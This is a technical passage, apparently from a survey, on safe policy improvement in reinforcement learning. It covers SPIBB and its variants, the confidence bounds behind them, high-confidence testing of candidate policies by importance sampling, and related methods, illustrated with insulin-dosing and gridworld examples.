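$\Pi_b$-SPIBB keeps the baseline probabilities of actions 1 and 4. It gives the remaining 0.7 to action 3, which has a higher estimate than action 2. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB also moves action 1's 0.1 to action 3, because action 1 has a low estimate. Action 4 has the highest estimate, but neither version raises its probability, because that estimate may rest on one or two lucky records. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and 3.2 under $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB. An unrestricted learner would always choose action 4, for an estimated value of 4.

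Only $\Pi_b$-SPIBB has a proof of safety. The proof does not cover dropping a rare action, which also relies on a poor estimate, since action 1's low returns in the log may be due to chance.

If the baseline dosing controller collected the log and always injects 8 units in a given state, every other dose in that state has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero. Both versions of SPIBB then have to keep the 8-unit dose in that state. They can shift probability among actions the baseline already takes, but they cannot introduce new ones, so exploration may die out over repeated rounds.

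### The theorem and its threshold

The theorem for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB covers environments with a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, and assumes that the baseline collected the log. It establishes the safe policy improvement guarantee with a tolerance of

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat G$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the return. $\hat G$ is the new policy's gain over the baseline, estimated with the model. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the permitted policies.

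The square root limits the model's transition error, which for each pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all next states. With the stated confidence, the limit holds for every pair above the threshold. The factor $|S||A|$ appears because the limit must hold for all pairs at once, and $2^{|S|}$ because it must hold for every set of possible next states. An error of size $e$ at each step can shift a policy's estimated performance by up to $2eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The proof allows for this shift twice, once for the new policy and once for the baseline, which gives the factor of 4.

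The proof does not require separate accurate estimates for rare state-action pairs, because it treats a free choice and any copied baseline actions that follow it as one long action. The baseline collected the log, so the log contains direct evidence of how these sequences turn out.

Laroche and colleagues also give a simpler condition on the counts:

$$N(s,a) \ge \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

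If every pair in the log satisfies the condition, even unrestricted learning from the log is safe to within $\zeta$. Their main test problem is a grid of 25 squares with 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05, the fraction is 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so the condition requires about 8.2 million visits to each pair. SPIBB's own theorem has a constant twice as large in front of the square root, so in the worst case, where $\hat G$ is zero, it requires four times as many visits, about 32.8 million. A patient injecting three times a day would need about 7,500 years to record even 8.2 million doses, all of which would have to be the same dose in the same state.

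The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20. With $N_{\min} = 20$, the first term of the theorem is 128, and $\hat G$ can reduce it by at most 1. The theorem then permits a loss of about 127 in a problem where no return exceeds 1, so even a policy that never reaches the goal would satisfy it. The theorem is correct, but its bound is too loose to guarantee anything about the policies that the experiments produced. A useful guarantee would require a threshold more than a million times higher, at which the algorithm would have copied the baseline everywhere. The case for SPIBB at the thresholds people use therefore has to rest on the experiments.

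### How reliable it was in practice

For problems with a finite number of states, Laroche and colleagues generated a random log, trained a policy with each method, and calculated each policy's true performance. They repeated this 100,000 times and report the mean performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. The mean over the worst 1% matters more for safety, because a method that does well on average can still occasionally produce a disastrous upgrade.

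On the grid, the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% and to each side 10%. The baseline has a performance of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Unrestricted batch learning improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log may contain only one or two examples of them, and the learner based its policy on those chance results. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. $\Pi_b$-SPIBB did slightly worse and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and logs of ten runs.

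One alternative, a robust method that maximizes performance in the worst environment compatible with the log, produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and did not pursue the goal. Another method subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. It did very well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like unrestricted learning, and at 0.004 its policies avoided the goal. The acceptance test of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe but performed well below the optimum, and it worked best when set to require only 10% confidence.

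The theorem assumes the baseline collected the data, so Laroche and colleagues also tried logs from a policy that acts at random. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly beat the other methods, but they were no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the logs held at most 20 runs. Unrestricted learning became safe with 100 runs, presumably because random behaviour leaves few actions untried.

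In a second set of experiments, each repetition used a new random environment with 50 states and a baseline of chosen quality. With a strong baseline, nine-tenths of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB had the best mean performance, and Laroche and colleagues judged only the two SPIBB versions safe in the worst 1% of runs. Their standard for safety did not require every run to match the baseline. They note that losing half the distance between the baseline and the optimum would still be a good result, since that distance is small, and that the theorem predicts such losses. But at a threshold of 10, the theorem allows losses far larger than any possible return, so it predicts very little.

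SPIBB was too cautious when the baseline was weak, only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the optimum. Almost any change was an improvement, and unrestricted learning and the penalty method did best both on average and in safety. SPIBB kept copying a bad policy until the logs grew larger. How much copying the baseline helps depends on how good it is, and SPIBB has no way to adjust its threshold for this.

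The third task was to steer a simulated helicopter towards a corner of a square by applying thrust in two dimensions. Position and velocity vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice and exact counts are useless. Laroche and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which sum each recorded state's similarity to the current one, and used a neural network to estimate values. They trained 300 policies for each threshold and log size. With 10,000 recorded steps, ordinary deep learning from the log averaged −0.5, well below the baseline, and the worst 10% of its runs had the lowest possible result. With any threshold of at least 1, the SPIBB version beat the baseline on average, and with thresholds of 8 or more it also did so in its worst 10% of runs. No theorem covers this version, because nothing relates a pseudo-count to the network's true error.

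### Comparing both policies in the same environment

SPIBB is a compromise. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, had posed the problem that it solves only approximately. Let $\Xi$ be the set of all environments $M$ that are compatible with the log at the chosen confidence. Their ideal upgrade solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \Xi}\ \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{baseline}})\big]$$

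The best solution is the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across the environments in the set. The baseline has zero gain over itself, so the best solution is never worse than the baseline in any of them.

The important feature is that both policies face the same environment. A simpler test estimates them separately and accepts a candidate only if its worst possible performance reaches the baseline's best possible performance. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible environments, in which the options perform as follows:

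| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Option A | 3 | 1 |
| Option B | 2 | 2 |
| A or B, with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The mixture gains 0.5 in both environments, but it fails the simpler test because its worst case of 1.5 is below the baseline's best case of 2. The baseline would fail this test against itself. An upgrade may also have to act at random to guarantee an improvement. In this example, A gains nothing in environment 2 and B gains nothing in environment 1, so no fixed choice between them guarantees a gain.

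The ideal problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Even finding the worst environment for one candidate is NP-hard. The difficulty disappears if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline then performs the same in every environment in the set. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that assumes these effects are known exactly. They argue that the baseline usually collected the log, so there is plenty of data on its actions.

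Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline occasionally takes every action, this assumption sets all errors to zero and leaves ordinary batch learning. A separate safety test could restore the guarantee, but they report that the test consistently failed in their experiments. SPIBB does not solve the ideal problem optimally, which lets it run about as fast as ordinary batch learning. It restricts the search in advance to policies that can be reliably compared with the baseline, given enough data.

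### A softer limit and a broken proof

The threshold in SPIBB is abrupt. With $N_{\min} = 20$, an action with 19 records may not gain any probability, while an action with 20 may take all the probability available. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced it with a budget in each state. Soft-SPIBB permits any change that satisfies

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{baseline}}(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

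Here $e(s,a)$ is an error limit that shrinks with the square root of the count. For action values on the grid at $\delta = 0.05$, it is about $4.07/\sqrt{N}$, which gives 0.20 for an action with 400 records, 0.41 for one with 100 and 2.04 for one with 4. With a budget of 0.5, the learner may move up to 0.82 of probability from the first action to the second, but only 0.22 from the first to the third. In experiments with random environments and strong baselines, an approximate version of Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It also did better on the helicopter task.

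Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety proofs. The first limits the loss to $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ but requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's estimated action values. Their algorithms meet this requirement only if they stop after one round of improvement. The second covers the full algorithms but needs an extra assumption that the average error limit at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the error limit at the current step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the next step's average limit can be at most about 5% above the current limit.

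Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Suppose the only action in a starting state leads to one of four final states with equal probability, and the log contains 400 runs. The starting state then has 400 records, but each final state has only about 100. With a quarter of the data, a final state has about twice the starting state's error limit, while the assumption permits an increase of only 5%. In general, $n$ equally likely outcomes raise the error limit by a factor of at least $\sqrt{n}$, so two outcomes break the assumption whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.71. In the random environments used by Nadjahi and colleagues, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption at any discount factor above 0.6. The second proof is therefore valid only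 under a condition that hardly ever holds, and the full algorithms have no guarantee.

Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring, as the first proof does, that the new policy look no worse than the baseline in every state in every round of the search. They also corrected the first proof. It had applied a standard inequality for averages of independent observations to values calculated from the model, which are not such averages. The corrected proof uses the average of the returns that followed each action in the log and assumes these returns are independent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the repaired algorithm then loses at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ from any state, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return of a single run.

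Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired guarantee on Wet Chicken, a problem in which a boat gets more reward the closer it is to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions, the baseline scored 29.5 and the optimum is 43.1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed minimum is 21.5. After 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.7, hardly more than the baseline. After a million steps, they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns. The bound held in all 10,000 runs, which the researchers take as a sign that it may be too loose.

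They calculated that $\Pi_b$-SPIBB would need a threshold of about 1.8 million visits to give the same guarantee on this problem, although the formula with their values gives about 2.1 million. They left it out of the test because it would almost always have returned the baseline. When they ignored the guarantees and tuned each method for performance, the best thresholds for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB were 7 and 10, and the soft methods did best with an error probability of 1, which means no confidence at all. The most reliable member of the SPIBB family in those tests was a variant that counts only increases in an uncertain action's probability against the budget, and it has no proof. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, which also lacks a proof, had usually beaten the version with one. Letting the learner drop uncertain actions seems to work well when the baseline already tends to choose good actions, but a worst-case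 proof cannot assume that it does.

### Tighter bounds

Much of SPIBB's enormous threshold comes from the factor $2^{|S|}$, which allows for an action that could lead to any state at all. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed it by splitting every transition into yes-or-no questions. Instead of estimating the probabilities of five possible next states together, the analysis asks whether the agent moved to the first state, then, if not, whether it moved to the second, and so on. Each question has a single unknown probability, and the answers together give back the original transition. The logarithm becomes

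$$\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

The split exists only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change. The required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. On the grid, the count drops from 32.8 million to about 18.3 million. For 100 states with 4 actions and an error probability of 0.1, it falls from about 100 million to 21 million. A second formula uses the exact distribution of the answers and lowers the count further, but Wienhöft and colleagues still calculate more than 10 million samples per pair for 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice.

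They therefore began their experiments with a small SPIBB threshold, calculated the tolerance it implies, and used the new formulas to find a lower threshold with the same tolerance. On the grid, the second formula began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB needed. This gain in efficiency does not make the guarantee usable, because the tolerance and the length of the runs still raise the threshold. A tolerance of 0.1 multiplies it by 100, and a discount factor of 0.95 multiplies it by 400.

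### When nobody has written down the baseline

An algorithm needs to know the baseline's action probabilities to copy it. An agent that upgrades itself can normally read them from its own code, but if the log comes from doctors who chose the doses themselves, there is no record of these probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the log. If the doctors chose 8 units in 90 of 100 similar cases, the estimated baseline gives that dose a probability of 0.9.

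The estimate adds to both the tolerance and the error probability. If $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward for a single step, and $\delta'$ the error probability set aside for the estimate, the guarantee becomes

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}, \qquad \hat\delta = \delta + 2\delta'$$

On the grid with $\delta' = 0.01$, the total error probability rises from 0.05 to 0.07. With 10,000 runs the extra tolerance is about 5, again more than any possible return, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs. As with SPIBB itself, the method works far better in experiments than its theorem guarantees. Simão and colleagues found that SPIBB lost little performance when it used the estimated baseline instead of the true one, and it still clearly beat the competing methods.

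### Neural networks and learned models

Counting fails when an agent sees images or text, because almost every state is new. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) deals with this by replacing the fixed log with fresh data, which the agent collects using its current policy. The agent learns a world model (a simulator of the environment) from these data and uses it to improve the policy. It also learns a representation, a compressed description that treats similar states as one.

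Thin evidence can mislead such an agent in two ways. First, the world model can be wrong about regions that the current policy rarely visits. In one of their examples, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every real reward is negative. Because the agent rarely goes there, the mistake barely affects the model's average accuracy, but a policy optimized in the model leads the agent straight to that region.

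The second problem comes from how the agent represents states. Suppose two states look the same to the agent because its current policy earns nearly the same in both. A new action earns 2 in the first state and loses 20 in the second, which occurs one time in ten. If the agent discovers the reward of 2 and adopts the action in both states, it averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. The agent could avoid this loss by separating the two states, but it has no reason to do so based on the old policy's data.

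Delgrange and colleagues avoid both problems by limiting how much the probability of any action may change in a single update. The ratio of new to old probability must stay between $2-C$ and $C$, for some $C$ between 1 and 2. With $C = 1.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, the same as in the PPO example earlier, so an action that the agent takes once in a thousand decisions can rise to at most 1.2 in a thousand. The probability of an action roughly replaces the count used in SPIBB, because an agent that learns from its own fresh data has few examples of actions it seldom takes. Unlike SPIBB, which may prevent a rare action from gaining any probability, this limit lets the probability grow gradually as new examples arrive.

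They proved that, with a finite number of states and actions, performance never falls from one update to the next and converges to the optimum. The proof assumes exact advantages, an initial policy that gives every action some probability, and updates that take every state into account. Further theorems extend the analysis to world models by bounding the gap between performance in the model and in the real environment, provided the model's prediction errors are small on the states the agent visits and the policy stays within the permitted range.

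On a standard set of 57 Atari games, the paper's practical algorithm matched or exceeded PPO and an earlier method that also learns a world model, so the limit need not hold learning back. The scores do not measure how often an individual update made the agent worse, which is what a safe policy improvement guarantee concerns.

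## Testing a candidate before it is deployed

The methods in the last two sections limit the changes a learner may make, and their proofs must cover the worst change within the limit. A test can be less conservative because it evaluates only one finished candidate. High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas and colleagues) lets the learner propose any policy, then uses logged runs to decide whether to install it.

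### One candidate, one test

The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It puts one fifth of the logged runs into a search set and the other four fifths into a test set.
2. It uses the search set to choose a single candidate.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. It installs the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

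The algorithm splits the data because testing many candidates on the same data inflates the error rate. With $\delta = 0.05$, a bad candidate passes by luck at most 5% of the time. If the algorithm tests two bad candidates and installs whichever passes, its error rate can reach 10%. With twenty bad candidates and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes can reach $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An optimizer that searches through policies may compare thousands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that extends this work, reports that error rates were far too high in preliminary experiments that used the whole log both to find the policy with the highest bound and to test it.

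With the split, the guarantee holds however the algorithm chooses its candidate. Even if the search overfits or relies on a false model, a bad candidate passes with probability at most $\delta$. This is probably the design's most attractive feature for a self-upgrading agent, because the test is valid even if the component that writes the upgrades is unreliable, provided that component has never had access to the test set.

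A careless search wastes the test on a policy that is unlikely to pass. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the search set to predict the lower bound each policy would get from a test set of the known size. Among the policies they expect to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated performance. If the minimum is 0.70, for example, they would choose a policy with an estimate of 0.75 and a predicted bound of 0.71 over one with an estimate of 0.80 and a predicted bound of 0.66. If no policy seems likely to pass, they submit the one with the highest predicted bound. Even so, Thomas notes that candidates often look safe during the search and then fail the test.

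### Estimating a policy that has never run

The test set contains runs of the incumbent, not of the candidate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to runs that the candidate would produce more often. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios of all its actions:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{candidate}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{incumbent}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

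Multiplying the run's return by $w$ gives its weighted return, and the average weighted return estimates the candidate's performance.

Take the two dosing policies from the discussion of trust regions. At every meal, the incumbent chooses between 8 and 9.5 units with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the candidate with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for the smaller dose and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for the larger one. If a run is a day with three meals, the log might contain these days:

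| Doses | Product of ratios | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 8, 9.5, 8 | 0.89 × 2 × 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 0.60 | 4.80 |

The incumbent gives three large doses on one day in 1,000, and the candidate would do so on eight in 1,000. Each such day in the log therefore counts as eight. The estimate's average over all the logs the clinic could collect equals the true value.

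This calculation doesn't require a model of the patient. The probability of a whole run includes the probabilities of the doses and of the patient's reactions to them. The reactions have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel out of the ratio.

However, the incumbent must sometimes take the actions the candidate would take. The original dosing formula always injects 8 units for the meal in the first section, while a CR of 8 always requires 9.5 units. Every logged run that includes this meal therefore has a weight of zero under the candidate, whatever its return. Because returns are between 0 and 1, this makes the estimate too low. The test remains safe, but it can never approve the new setting unless the clinic randomizes its doses.

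### Why long runs need so much data

The weights average 1, but they spread out as runs get longer. In the example, the average squared ratio for one dose is

$$0.9 \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^2 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right)^2 = 0.711 + 0.4 = 1.11$$

The incumbent draws each dose independently, so for $T$ doses the average squared weight is $(10/9)^T$ and the variance is $(10/9)^T - 1$. The variance is 0.37 for a day with three doses, 8.1 for a week with 21, and about 13,000 for a month with 90.

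If every return were 1, so that only the weights varied, the clinic would need about 150 day-long runs, 3,300 week-long runs or 5.25 million month-long runs to bring the standard error of the estimate down to 0.05. The two policies differ by the same small amount at every meal in all three cases, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Thomas illustrates the problem with a gridworld in which the incumbent moves in a random direction for up to 100 steps. The incumbent's performance is 0.836 and the candidate's is 0.900. The average of the weighted returns from 500,000 runs matched the candidate's performance to three decimal places. Yet about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3, although no actual return can exceed 1. The estimate from a small log will usually be too low because the log contains none of the rare large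 values, but occasionally the log will contain one and the estimate will be much too high.

Two refinements reduce the noise. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios for the decisions that came before it, since a dose at dinner cannot affect the reward after breakfast. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces a bias. With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's return, so it estimates the incumbent's performance. With more runs, the estimate shifts towards the candidate's performance.

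### Three lower bounds

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, introduced a method for computing a lower confidence bound from such logs. A standard tool for this purpose, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts a margin from the average of $n$ values that lie between 0 and $b$:

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the clinic ran a supervised trial of the candidate itself, every weight would be 1. With $b = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 runs, the margin would be 0.039. If it instead used logged weeks of 21 doses each, a weight could be as large as $2^{21}$, about 2.1 million, and the margin would be 81,000. In Thomas's gridworld experiments, Hoeffding's inequality never produced a bound above zero, so it added nothing to the fact that returns cannot be negative.

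The concentration inequality in high-confidence policy improvement avoids this by capping every weighted return at a threshold $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true performance. The bound is

$$\bar Y - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the capped values and $s$ is their standard deviation. A low cap throws away much of the candidate's estimated performance, and a high cap makes the middle term large. The algorithm chooses $c$ on a small part of the data, a twentieth in the 2015 paper, and computes the bound on the rest. Choosing the cap on the same data would break the proof.

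Student's t-test replaces both margins with $t s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. It assumes the average is normally distributed. This assumption becomes more accurate as the log grows, but a few very large weights can make it inaccurate even in a large log.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average instead. It draws 2,000 new samples from the logged values, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. The version that Thomas and colleagues use also corrects for bias and skew. It assumes that resampling the log imitates collecting new logs.

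The choice between a concentration inequality and a t-test can decide whether an upgrade goes ahead. Suppose 1,000 weighted returns have an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 1, and none exceeds a cap of 10. The concentration inequality subtracts 0.17 from the average and gives a lower bound of 0.63, while the t-test subtracts 0.05 and gives 0.75. If the required minimum is 0.70, the candidate passes only under the t-test.

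Thomas and colleagues measured how often each 95% bound exceeded the true average. They drew random samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution whose long upper tail resembles that of weighted returns, and repeated the calculation 100,000 times.

| Bound | Assumption about the average | Measured error rate (5% allowed) | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | 0% | Safe |
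| t-test | It is normally distributed | Below 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones | Semi-safe |
| Bootstrap | Resampling reproduces its distribution | About 5% at every size | Semi-safe |

A safe algorithm, in their terminology, meets the guarantee while assuming only that a fixed set of probabilities governs the environment. A semi-safe algorithm would be safe except that it also makes a false but reasonable assumption. The t-test erred less often than allowed because small samples tend to miss the long tail, which lowers both the sample average and the bound. No theorem guarantees that it will also do so for other distributions. When Thomas repeated the experiment a million times, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

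Thomas and colleagues defend the semi-safe versions because real environments change over time, so assuming fixed probabilities may be a bigger mistake than assuming that the average is normally distributed. They add that medical researchers commonly rely on the same kind of bootstrap. These are fair reasons to use the approximations, but an agent that treats $\delta$ as a strict limit cannot rely on the approximations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still uses the t-test, applying it to language models to test a candidate against a safety requirement after a separate search, and acknowledges that the bound is exact only for a normal distribution.

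The bias of weighted importance sampling can also distort the test's result. In one of Thomas's gridworld comparisons, the incumbent was better than the candidate, and the bootstrap bound computed from small logs was on average higher than the candidate's true performance. Thomas argues that this does little harm because the bound still tends to stay below the incumbent's performance, so it should not make a worse candidate look like an improvement. This argument holds if the required minimum equals the incumbent's performance. If the user sets the minimum slightly lower, say at 0.68 when the incumbent is at 0.70, a candidate with a true performance of 0.60 could get a bound of 0.69 and pass.

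### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on three problems, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a minimum equal to the initial policy's estimated performance. In the hill-climbing problem, mountain car, the car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the one in front. They ran the search and test 100 times for each log size. With 50 runs in the log, the version with the concentration inequality never changed the policy. With 900 runs, it found improvements. With 5,000, all three versions reached an optimal policy, and the bootstrap version needed the least data.

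The gridworld had 16 squares and at most ten steps per run. The researchers' hand-written initial policy had a performance of 0.22. In Thomas's later experiments on this problem, only one version, which combined the bootstrap with a safeguard against overfitting, improved the policy using a log of 50 runs. With 700 runs, every version improved it.

The digital marketing problem was to choose between two groups of advertisements for each visitor to a website, over at most ten visits. Adobe researchers built a simulator from a large company's data, and the dissertation's experiments used runs from that simulator. In one experiment, the incumbent's click rate was 0.432%, and the candidate's true rate, measured over two million simulated runs, was 0.496%. The concentration inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447% on the candidate's rate, using data from 100,000 logged users, a tenth of whom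 had seen advertisements chosen at random. The test could therefore certify a relative gain of about 3%, while the real gain was about 15%.

Thomas and colleagues also ran an incremental version that repeats the search and test as new data arrive (the paper's formula for its error over many rounds was wrong, and Thomas later corrected it). With 200 runs of mountain car, the incremental version reached a performance of 0.7 to 0.86, while a single large upgrade reached about 0.6 with the t-test or the bootstrap. Each improved policy visits better parts of the problem, so its runs give more information about the next candidate. This is direct evidence for upgrading in small steps, at least when each step brings in new data.

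The incremental version made no errors in the gridworld and marketing experiments. On mountain car, its error rate stayed below 0.6% for every bound, compared with the 5% allowed. One likely reason is that the required minimum stayed at the initial policy's performance while the policies improved, so later candidates exceeded it by a wide margin. These experiments also reused old test data, and the proof covers that reuse only until the first upgrade.

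Conservative policy iteration required far more data. In the gridworld, Thomas and colleagues found that it needed more than 1,400 runs, the most their plots covered, to make a single change. Thomas concedes that the comparison is unfair. Kakade and Langford's analysis was meant to show how the need for data grows with the size of the problem, not to supply practical sample sizes. Their method also has an advantage over the test. If the policy is far enough from the optimum, the method will, with high probability, change and improve it after an amount of data calculable in advance. High-confidence policy improvement may return "no solution found" indefinitely.

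Runs were short in all three problems. Two of the problems limited them to ten steps or visits. In the third, mountain car, Thomas and colleagues held each action for 20 time steps, so an optimal run took five decisions instead of about 100. Thomas acknowledges that problems with long runs, or with a candidate very different from the incumbent, are often still too hard.

### Why candidates close to the incumbent pass more easily

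A candidate's distance from the incumbent affects the test as strongly as the length of the runs. The dosing candidate above is equivalent to a blend of the incumbent and a policy that always injects 9.5 units, with a mixing weight $\alpha$ of 1/9. The table shows how the weights over a week of 21 doses change as $\alpha$ increases. The last column gives the number of logged weeks needed for a standard error of 0.05, again with every return equal to 1.

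| Mixing weight | Probability of 9.5 units | Variance of the weights | Logged weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 3,300 |
| 2/9 | 0.3 | 2,300 | 900,000 |
| 4/9 | 0.5 | 2.1 billion | 830 billion |

Doubling the change from 1/9 to 2/9 multiplies the amount of data required by more than 270. Capping the weighted returns reduces the noise, but it also discards much of the estimate for a distant candidate, which comes mostly from a few runs with huge weights. A distant candidate may therefore fail the test even if it is much better. The rule doesn't penalize distance, so the preference for nearby candidates comes entirely from the data.

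Thomas and colleagues use the effect when data are scarce. They search only blends of the initial policy and another policy, with weight $\alpha$ on the other policy. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 can only move to a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small $\alpha$ prevents overfitting but also rules out the best policies. They choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on most of the search set and checking the result on the rest. On mountain car, this safeguard reduced the data that the concentration inequality needed from 900 runs to 400. With plenty of data, it sometimes made the results slightly worse by restricting the search unnecessarily.

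In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a separate scoring program picks one. With $N = 1$ this is the original model, and a larger $N$ moves the system further from it, so the distance is a single number. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, estimate the performance of each $N$ from logged responses of the original model. They compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement for each candidate $N$, choose the $N$ with the highest bound, and keep $N = 1$ if no bound is positive.

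Multiplying the ratios of thousands of tokens would be hopeless, and many providers do not reveal the probabilities anyway. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the weight of a whole response depends only on its rank. If a fraction $u$ of the model's responses to the same prompt score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is

$$w = N u^{N-1}$$

For $N = 4$, a response in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.5 and one at the top has a weight of 4. No weight can exceed $N$, however long the response is. The average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, which rises from 2.3 at $N = 4$ to 32 at $N = 64$. The noise therefore grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so a large $N$ still needs more evidence than a small one.

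The caution is useful here because the score is only a stand-in for what the user wants. Schweisthal and colleagues found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the average score of the chosen response kept rising with $N$, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Their bounds hold for all values of $N$ at once, so testing several candidates does not invalidate them. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate only as the log grows, so the method is semi-safe in Thomas's terms.

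### Abstaining where the evidence is weak

A candidate can also stay close to the incumbent by changing only the decisions for which there is good evidence. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to problems with one decision per person, such as whether to treat a patient. The method finds the policy with the highest estimated performance, then collects the others whose estimated performance is close to it. Where one of these near-optimal policies disagrees with the top one, the learner may abstain and let the baseline decide.

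The search scores an abstention as the average result of treating and not treating, plus a small bonus $p$. With $p = 0.05$, abstaining scores higher than either option wherever their results differ by less than 0.10. SPIBB, described in the previous section, copies the baseline where the log contains few examples, while Sawarni and colleagues' method can also copy it where examples are plentiful but the choice makes little difference.

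The test uses held-out data to estimate the difference in performance between the candidate and the baseline. Patients for whom the two policies make the same decision contribute zero to this difference and add no noise. If changing every decision gives the estimated difference a standard deviation of 1 per patient, changing only a fifth of them gives about 0.45, assuming the noise is similar for all patients and the average gain is small. If most of the benefit comes from that fifth, a candidate that changes only those decisions is much easier to certify than one that changes them all.

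Sawarni and colleagues try five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, which produce up to five candidates, from bold to cautious. They test the candidates in that order and install the first whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero, so a cautious candidate can still be installed if a bolder one fails. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, they allow each test only a 1% chance. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.64 to 2.33, so each test needs about twice as much data to certify the same gain.

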